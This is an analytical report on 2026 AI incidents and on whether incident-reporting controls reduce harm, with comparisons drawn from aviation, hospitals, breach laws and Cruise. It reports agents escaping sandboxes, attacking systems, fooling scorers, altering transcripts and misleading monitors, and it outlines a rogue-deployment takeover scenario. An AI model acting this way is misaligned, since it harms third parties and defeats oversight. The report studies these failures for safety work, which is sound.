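Anthropic's simulated versions of the incidents give some evidence, because older and newer models went through the same tests. In the hacking exercise, a model could succeed only by going outside the permitted area. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model faked an identity, planted something malicious, deceived a person or broke into someone else's system. A second set of tasks, in ordinary software work, measured how often models tried to escape their sandbox.

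| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking exercise | Attempted escape in software tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newest models did far better than Mythos 5 in the hacking exercise, but no better than Opus 4.6 or 4.7. Mythos 5 did unusually badly, so comparing them with it alone exaggerates the progress. The evidence of improvement is stronger for attempted escapes, where both new models did better than every older model in the table.

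Anthropic thinks the hacking rates are probably too high, because the exercise was designed to provoke bad behavior. It also doesn't know how often the necessary conditions, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in real use. The new models took severely harmful actions only when they had written, correctly, that the situation was fake. This makes their actions less alarming, but Mythos 5 had also written that its situation was fake when it attacked real systems.

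The comparison shows that newer models behave better in these exercises, but there is another reason not to treat it as proof that Anthropic's response to the incidents made them better. Anthropic began closely tracking biased reasoning, one of the two faults it blames for the incidents, only when it investigated them. It attributes the newer models' lower rates of this fault to other changes in training.

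Anthropic has made these exercises a standard part of its pre-release testing. They will help it notice if the same fault returns, but they will become weaker evidence of general good behavior if developers adjust their models until they pass. A better test of a fix would use situations that the people who trained the model had never seen.

A correction may also address the wrong problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complains that OpenAI wrongly sees the failure as mostly prosaic. Stronger sandboxes and faster alerts would not change what the agents were willing to do. The criticism is somewhat unfair, because OpenAI also plans to train agents to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from strangers. But OpenAI can test a sandbox by attacking it, and has no equally direct way to test whether a model will behave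 well in a situation nobody has thought of.

### What nobody can recall

All of these corrections depend on the developer controlling the model, which it no longer does once it has published the weights. Safety advocates worry about freely downloadable models because people can sometimes strip away their guardrails and because a release is almost impossible to undo (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). The developer can publish a safer version, but it cannot shut down copies of the old one or make anyone switch. Freely downloadable models are roughly three to six months behind the best closed ones, so ones with abilities like those of OpenAI's agents may soon be available, and nobody would be able to withdraw them.

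Published weights also have benefits. Hugging Face used a downloadable model to investigate the attack after commercial models refused to help. Dozens of companies, led by the chipmaker Nvidia, have formed an alliance to develop open tools for cyber defence. The permanence of a release is therefore a reason for more testing beforehand, but not necessarily for a ban.

Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. A developer that detects the theft can warn others and try to find out who has the copy, but it cannot roll back a model on somebody else's computers.

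Some harms are permanent even when the developer keeps full control. PyPI quickly removed Mythos 5's malicious package, but 15 systems had already run it. Their owners could replace stolen passwords and rebuild the machines, but nobody can reliably delete an intruder's copy of private data. Protection against such actions has to come almost entirely from preventing them.

### Was the Hugging Face attack the last warning?

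In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, argued, as a personal view, that the attack might be the last warning of its kind before an AI system does something people cannot reverse.

In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects to fool a scorer. Six months earlier, the typical known case of cheating involved one agent that edited a test or opened an answer file. Cotra considers the July case more than halfway from those earlier cases to a full AI takeover that begins inside an AI company.

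Cotra expects that by about the end of February 2027, frontier agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment, meaning copies of a model that run on the company's computers without the company's knowledge. These copies could interfere with security and monitoring, recruit newer models, and gradually gain control of the company as it handed more of its work to AI. The July agents left plenty of evidence because they were trying to fool an automated scorer, not people. Agents that try to deceive people might leave much less, and companies might fix only the visible symptoms.

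If Cotra is right, all the corrections described above could fail at once. Staff cannot stop an agent they don't know about, and a rollback achieves little if hidden copies can tamper with the next version.

The best reply to Cotra rests on evidence from OpenAI and Anthropic, although neither company presented it as one. OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or evaluations, and it says this monitoring would have caught the July agents before the breach. On this view, the agents got that far because nobody was watching those runs, and somebody would notice the next attempt much sooner. When Anthropic simulated the attack, only the model it had trained to cheat attacked Hugging Face. More capable models may therefore not become more dangerous in this way if developers can keep cheating out of their training.

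This is a good reply about agents like those of July, which wrote openly about their plans, but it is weaker against agents that try to mislead the monitor. Mythos 5's reasoning misled the Anthropic monitor, which flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when it could read that reasoning, but about 50% when researchers showed it only the actions and results. In the research model's case, however, the monitor caught the attack only because the model had written about the harm. A developer would therefore need one monitor that reads the agent's reasoning and another that sees only its actions and results, and an agent that hid its intentions and acted discreetly might still get past both.

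Events since August do not settle the matter. Other agents have visibly misbehaved, including those that tried to break into Epoch AI's website in October, so warnings have not stopped. But none of the later cases was on the same scale, and a successful rogue deployment would by definition be missing from the public record. Data centre operators could look for one by comparing what every machine is running with a list of approved work. Hidden copies need computing power whatever they write in their reasoning, so this check could find them, as long as agents cannot alter the list or the measurements.

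## Have these controls reduced harm in other industries?

AI developers have not used these controls long enough to show whether they reduce harm. Airlines, hospitals and retailers have used similar ones for years, and researchers have studied some of them carefully. But many of the studies measure activity, such as how many reports staff file or how many recommendations investigators make. A hospital that doubles its incident reports may still injure just as many patients, particularly if nobody acts on the reports.

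### Aviation's limited immunity

An airline pilot who misreads an instruction and climbs to the wrong altitude can report the mistake to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has run since 1976. NASA returns a dated slip as proof of the report. The regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), normally cannot use the confidential report to punish the pilot.

The FAA may still learn of the mistake from another source, such as radar. It can then put the violation on the pilot's record, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported within ten days. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a reason to report even when they think the FAA already knows. The protection applies only to the FAA's penalties,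 so an injured passenger could still sue.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls the system the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a non-regulatory body. Its record of winning reporters' trust supports that description, but its effect on accidents is much harder to establish. The system started nationwide, so there was no comparable group of pilots without it. Flying has also become safer for other reasons, including better engines, collision-avoidance equipment and crew training. As with AI incident databases, a change in the number of reports doesn't show whether the system reduced harm.

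Fatal accidents are also too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose a country has four fatal crashes a year and a reporting system prevents one of them each year. Because crash numbers vary by chance, researchers would need about 55 years of data from before the system and 55 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Developers replace AI models within months, so this comparison would be hopeless for the most serious AI incidents.

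The FAA's promise not to punish pilots is also valuable to them, because a pilot who loses a licence cannot work. Frontier AI developers in the US need no licence to train a model, and the fines in the state reporting laws are small for companies of their size. A regulator that promised not to punish them would be offering them much less, so it should expect a weaker response.

### How much harm do hospital reporting systems miss?

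Hospitals offer better evidence on whether people report incidents at all, because researchers can compare the reports with patients' medical records. The US health department's inspector general did this in *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (HHS OIG, 2012). The office randomly sampled 780 patients who had left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records, and doctors then reviewed the suspicious cases. They found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient.

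The investigators then asked the hospitals which of these events were in their reporting systems. The hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems had captured 40 (14%). Serious harm did not make a report more likely. Staff had reported two of the 18 events that killed or permanently disabled a patient.

Hospital managers thought staff had not recognised most of the unreported events as reportable. Sometimes there was no obvious error, or the harm was a known side effect of the treatment. Staff reported every fall in the sample but only one of 17 events involving catheters, which often cause infections. Safety training often covered falls, and catheter infections were common enough to seem normal.

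OpenAI's staff may have made a similar mistake in June 2026, when they let a hacking test continue after an alert about network scanning. If the scanning seemed normal to them, a general instruction to "report anything unusual" would not have helped much. HHS OIG recommended that health agencies give hospitals a list of potentially reportable events, which supports the case for a fixed list of AI near misses.

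*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) found an even larger gap. It compared ways of finding harm in 795 patient records from three large American hospitals. With the Global Trigger Tool, reviewers look through each record for clues that something may have gone wrong, and examine it more closely when they find one. This method found 354 of 393 known events (90%), according to AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety. The hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had found four, or about 1%, according to American Medical News (2011). Three hospitals are too few to represent the whole country, but the inspector general's national sample also showed a gap.

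The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* (2025) gives the main findings, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the numbers.

| | Patients from 2008 | Patients from 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful events hospitals answered about | 293 | 266 |
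| Captured by the hospital | 40 | 94 |
| Investigated | 28 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
| Followed by changes | 5 | 11 |

The share captured rose from 14% to at least 35%, but part of this rise may be because the later study also counted events captured by surveillance systems other than incident reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%, so hospitals seem to have learned more from looking for harm than from staff reports.

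Legal duties did not ensure that hospitals reported harm either. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* examined the 94 captured events and found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them to an outside body, but hospitals had reported only five. The hospitals already knew about these events, so better detection would not have fixed the problem. AI regulators should check whether developers comply instead of assuming that a new duty will produce the reports.

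None of these studies shows whether reporting makes patients safer. A single report can reveal a dangerous drug label and prevent many injuries, even if staff report only 1% of harm. The studies do show that a hospital cannot judge its safety by counting its reports, and the same must be true of an AI developer.

The method would also work well for AI. A developer could review a random sample of transcripts for signs of trouble and count how many of the incidents it finds had already been reported. But unlike a patient's infection, an AI agent can alter the records under review. OpenAI's agents altered entries in at least 96 of their own transcripts, so reviewers would also need to check network or payment records that the agents could not reach.

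### Do breach-notification laws reduce identity theft?

Some of the best evidence on mandatory disclosure comes from laws that require companies to tell people when their data has been stolen. American states introduced these laws at different times, so researchers can compare states that had just passed one with states that had not. California's took effect in 2003, and 45 states had one by the end of 2009.

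*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) illustrates the basic method with Colorado, which adopted a breach notification law, and New Mexico, which at that time had not.

| Identity-theft reports per 100,000 people | 2006 | 2007 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado | 92.5 | 89 | −3.5 |
| New Mexico | 83 | 87.5 | +4.5 |

Colorado's rate fell by only 3.5 reports per 100,000 people, but if it would otherwise have risen as New Mexico's did, the law prevented 8 reports per 100,000. This difference-in-differences estimate depends on the assumption that the two states would have followed the same trend without the law, so researchers prefer to compare many states over many years.

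Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, used data from 2002 to 2009 to estimate that disclosure laws cut identity theft caused by data breaches by 6.1%. A working-paper version gives 5.7%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. That version used complaints to the Federal Trade Commission from all 50 states over 16 half-year periods (800 observations) and adjusted for income, unemployment, population and other kinds of fraud.

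This is an estimate of harm, but it isn't very stable. When the researchers measured thefts per 100,000 people instead of the logarithm of total thefts, the estimated reduction was 4.1% and the statistical evidence was weaker. Security expert Bruce Schneier reports in *State Data Breach Notification Laws* that an earlier draft, with data only up to 2007, found a 2% reduction.

The whole fall is also hard to attribute to breaches, because the complaints covered every kind of identity theft, including theft from wallets and rubbish bins. Romanosky and colleagues cite an estimate that companies' data breaches cause up to 35% of identity thefts whose source is known. If the laws reduced only these thefts, they would have had to cut them by at least 17% to bring the total down by 6.1% (0.061 / 0.35 ≈ 0.17). That seems a lot, given how few people act on the warnings. After a breach at the data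 broker ChoicePoint, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people offered free credit monitoring used it. People who did react may also have protected themselves against other kinds of theft, which would make the 6.1% fall more plausible.

Kesari used data from a longer period and a more flexible method, which compares each state with a weighted mix of other states that had similar earlier trends. This made it possible to estimate the effects of particular provisions.

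| Provision | Estimated change in identity-theft reports |
|---|---|
| A state's first notification law | −5.6% |
| Companies must tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Companies must notify people by a fixed deadline | −9.3% |
| Companies must tell credit-reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Consumers can sue | −3.4% |
| Companies must disclose even low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The figures are averages, and some states saw increases where the average fell. The pattern still makes sense, because regulators and credit agencies have more expertise than most consumers and can act for thousands of people at once. But the study cannot show exactly what they did with the information.

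The last row is the most surprising, since there is no obvious reason for extra disclosure to cause identity theft. More letters may have led more victims to complain without changing the number of thefts, but Kesari doubts this because other notification rules did not raise complaints. Alternatively, people who receive many warnings about harmless incidents may start to ignore the serious ones. Whatever the explanation, the result is a reason not to require AI developers to report every oddity to everyone.

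In *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?*, Greenwood and Vaaler (2023) found no decrease in the number or size of breaches after states passed these laws, and no later decrease in the misuse of stolen data. They consider their estimates precise enough to rule out a meaningful effect, and suggest that inconsistent rules and poor public information may explain why the laws failed.

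Greenwood and Vaaler's result on the number of breaches is weaker evidence against notification laws than it looks, because these laws make companies reveal breaches they would once have kept quiet. The recorded number can rise even while the true number falls. For this reason, Romanosky and colleagues studied identity theft instead. But increased disclosure does not explain why Greenwood and Vaaler found no reduction in misuse. Together, the studies suggest that basic notification laws reduce harm slightly or not at all, though the case for requiring companies to tell a regulator is somewhat better.

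AI incidents resemble data breaches when an agent steals passwords or personal data, because an early warning lets victims change their passwords. The evidence from data breaches is much less relevant when an agent deceives its developer inside a sealed test, since consumers could not act on the news. A regulator or rival developer could, which is a reason to send such reports to them first. The benefit of AI incident reporting would also be hard to measure, because the AI laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to the same handful of developers, whereas the breach studies compared 50 states and covered thousands of companies.

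### Does bad publicity make companies safer?

Supporters of disclosure laws often expect them to work through reputation. If customers abandon a company after a breach, other companies should spend more on security to avoid losing theirs. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) tested whether customers abandoned Home Depot, an American home-improvement chain, after a journalist revealed in September 2014 that criminals had stolen its customers' payment-card details. Home Depot estimated that the thieves took 56 million card numbers.

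The researchers compared 20 weeks of debit-card sales at two groups of Home Depot stores. In the first group, 188 stores had a branch of Lowe's, the chain's main rival, within three miles, so angry customers could easily switch. The other 114 stores had no Lowe's that close. Sales in both groups followed much the same course after the news, so the researchers found no evidence that customers had punished the company. They suggest that the laws may therefore be ineffective.

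The evidence does not support such a strong conclusion. The estimated effect on sales was about zero, but its standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of roughly 16% to a rise of 19%. The estimate for store visits is more precise and makes a fall of more than about 5% unlikely. The comparison would miss any loss that affected both groups equally, for example if people everywhere put off kitchen repairs. Hydari and colleagues also cite a study of another retailer, whose customers spent less through the breached sales channel, though the effect faded.

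Publicity had a much clearer effect on workplace safety. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers that had broken safety rules, generally only when the fine exceeded a set amount. Employers fined just above this cutoff are probably much like those fined just below it, except for the press release. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used the cutoff to separate the effect of publicity from the effect of the inspection and fine.

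After an OSHA press release, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. The American Economic Association, which published the study, reports 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles. OSHA would have needed 210 additional inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. In an earlier working paper, Johnson (2017) calls this general deterrence, meaning that companies improve to avoid becoming the next target.

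Johnson's study is the most convincing evidence that disclosure can reduce harm, because it found fewer injuries as well as better compliance, and its cutoff comes close to a randomized experiment. But according to the American Economic Association, companies improved only where they faced a threat of union action, so employers seem to have feared their workers more than their customers.

AI companies have almost no unions, so they may not face the same pressure. But their researchers are hard to replace and could press for changes by threatening to leave. News of a failure also reaches all frontier developers quickly because there are so few of them. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 led Anthropic to search its own records within days, which resembles the effect on neighbouring workplaces. That is a single case, and Anthropic may have been reacting more to the technical warning than to the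 bad publicity.

A more important difference is that OSHA publicised violations its own inspectors had found, so employers could not avoid a press release by staying silent. Most information about AI incidents comes from developers, and publicly shaming every company that reported an incident would give them a strong reason to report less. Johnson's result therefore supports publishing what independent inspectors find much more than it supports shaming companies for what they report themselves.

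### Do investigations and debriefs prevent repeats?

Hospitals have conducted root-cause analyses for many years, and these often end in weak recommendations. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) examined every such analysis of a serious event in the public health system in Victoria, Australia, from 2010 to 2015. The 227 analyses came from 36 health services and contained 1,137 recommendations. A patient-safety expert classified each recommendation using criteria from the US Department of Veterans Affairs.

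Hibbert and colleagues found that 8% of the recommendations were strong, 44% were medium and 48% were weak. There were about 91 strong recommendations, or two for every five investigations. A strong recommendation changes the equipment or process to make the mistake difficult or impossible, while a weak one depends on people remembering to behave differently. The table gives examples of each and shows how the same idea applies to AI agents.

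| Strength | In a hospital | For AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | A feeding tube that does not fit an intravenous line | A test network with no route to the internet |
| Medium | A checklist before surgery | A second model that checks risky actions |
| Weak | A reminder to read labels carefully | An instruction to stay inside the test environment |

The study shows what investigators recommended but does not show what happened to patients afterwards. The labels are an expert's judgement of how well each type of change is likely to work, so a weak recommendation may sometimes succeed, and a strong one has no effect if the hospital never carries it out. Still, the results show that investigators can identify a cause and then recommend little more than being careful.

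Training is harder to classify for AI than for people. A course for nurses reaches only those who attend, and some will forget it. When a developer retrains a model, every copy changes at once. That could make retraining a stronger correction than training nurses, but it may last only until the next model, whereas a hospital that installs safer tubes doesn't have to reinstall them every few months. Anthropic, for example, released a version of Claude Mythos 5 without some early training tasks that taught respect for limits, and later called this a mistake.

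Less formal reviews have better evidence behind them. In a debrief, people who have just finished a task discuss what happened and what to do differently next time. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (Tannenbaum and Cerasoli, 2013) combined results from 46 samples totaling 2,136 people and estimated that well-run debriefs improve performance by about 20–25%. Keiser and Arthur (2021) later combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a slightly larger effect.

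Both analyses measure the improvement in standard deviations, which describe how much people's results normally vary. The improvement was 0.67 standard deviations in the first analysis and 0.79 in the second. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of the people who had not in the first analysis, and about 79% in the second.

Those large effects are on performance, often in training exercises or simulations. The same people usually try a similar task again soon afterwards, so they can easily apply what they have just learned. Serious incidents rarely repeat so closely, and a team can get better at an exercise without preventing real harm.

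This evidence applies best to the people who respond to AI incidents. A developer could run a shutdown drill, discuss what went wrong and run it again the same week. OpenAI might also have benefited from a debrief between June 27 and July 7 that brought together research staff who understood the agents' message board and the leaders deciding whether to restart the tests. The studies give no reason to think that asking an AI model to reflect on its mistakes would have a similar effect.

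### Crash reports and the Cruise case

Automated vehicles are the closest of these examples to frontier AI, because one company's software controls many machines. Since June 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. Companies had one day to report a serious crash and ten days to send an update. In 2025 NHTSA extended the one-day deadline to five days.

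Because of the order, the public has far more information about these crashes than about most AI incidents, but this has not shown that reporting makes the vehicles safer. NHTSA warns that the totals do not account for how far each company's vehicles drive, so a company with more crashes may simply have a larger fleet. Nobody appears to have isolated the order's effect on injuries, which would be difficult because the order covered the whole industry from the start.

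A crash in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, shows the uses and limits of such a duty. A car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the fact that its robotaxi had dragged a pedestrian. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise and General Motors hired to investigate, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met regulators the day after the crash. Staff tried to show the regulators a video of the crash, but a poor internet connection interrupted it, and nobody told them what they had missed. California's motor vehicle department said it learned of the dragging from another agency.

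California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise soon stopped its driverless service nationwide. In November it recalled the software in 950 vehicles so that they would stay still after a similar crash. It later paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

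The fines came to about $2.1 million, or 0.02% of that spending, so the threat of losing a permit was probably a much stronger reason to be honest. State AI laws rely on fines of a similar size, and a developer does not need a state permit to train or test a model. The EU can restrict a model's sale, which is closer to California's power over Cruise, but this would do little about a model the developer uses only internally.

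Cruise's recall also shows an advantage of shared software, because one update could correct the fault in every vehicle. Cruise estimated that, without the update, a similar crash causing serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. That is a real danger for a large fleet, even though a single car might never have such a crash again. The same reasoning applies to an AI model with millions of users, as long as the developer controls every copy.

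The case is weak evidence on whether the correction reduced injuries, because suspending the service removed both any danger from Cruise's driverless cars and any safety benefit they had over human drivers. The evidence was also unusually good, because the taxi recorded video and had no ability or reason to alter it. If Cruise had been an AI agent with control over its own records, regulators might have had nothing to compare with the incomplete report.

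### Could AI developers produce better evidence?

AI developers can run experiments that hospitals and airlines cannot, because they can give the same task to thousands of copies of a model. A developer could randomly assign a new monitor to half of its simulated tests and count the harmful actions in each half. Since the tests are simulated, running some without the monitor would not endanger anyone.

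Even so, the worst incidents may be too rare to show whether a control works. About one in 23,500 of the runs in Anthropic's first review belonged to a known incident. With 100,000 runs in each group, a monitor that prevented half of such incidents would reduce the expected number from about four to two, and a drop that small could easily happen by chance. Researchers could instead count an earlier warning sign, such as an attempt to leave the test environment. If this happened in one run in 500 and the monitor also halved it, the expected number would fall from 200 to 100, a clear difference.

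The result would then show an effect on a warning sign, and researchers would still have to show that fewer warning signs mean less harm. That link is quite strong for internet access in sealed tests, since none of Anthropic's four incidents could have happened without that access. It is weaker for signs such as suspicious wording in a chain of thought, which a model could learn to avoid while behaving just as badly.

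Copies of a model can also influence one another, but the usual calculation treats each run as independent evidence. In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents used the same message board. If one had found a way around the monitor and told the rest, hundreds of failures would have had a single cause. Researchers should therefore assign the monitor to whole groups of agents that cannot communicate with other groups, and compare groups instead of runs. A test with 200,000 runs in 20 groups might then provide only 20 independent results.
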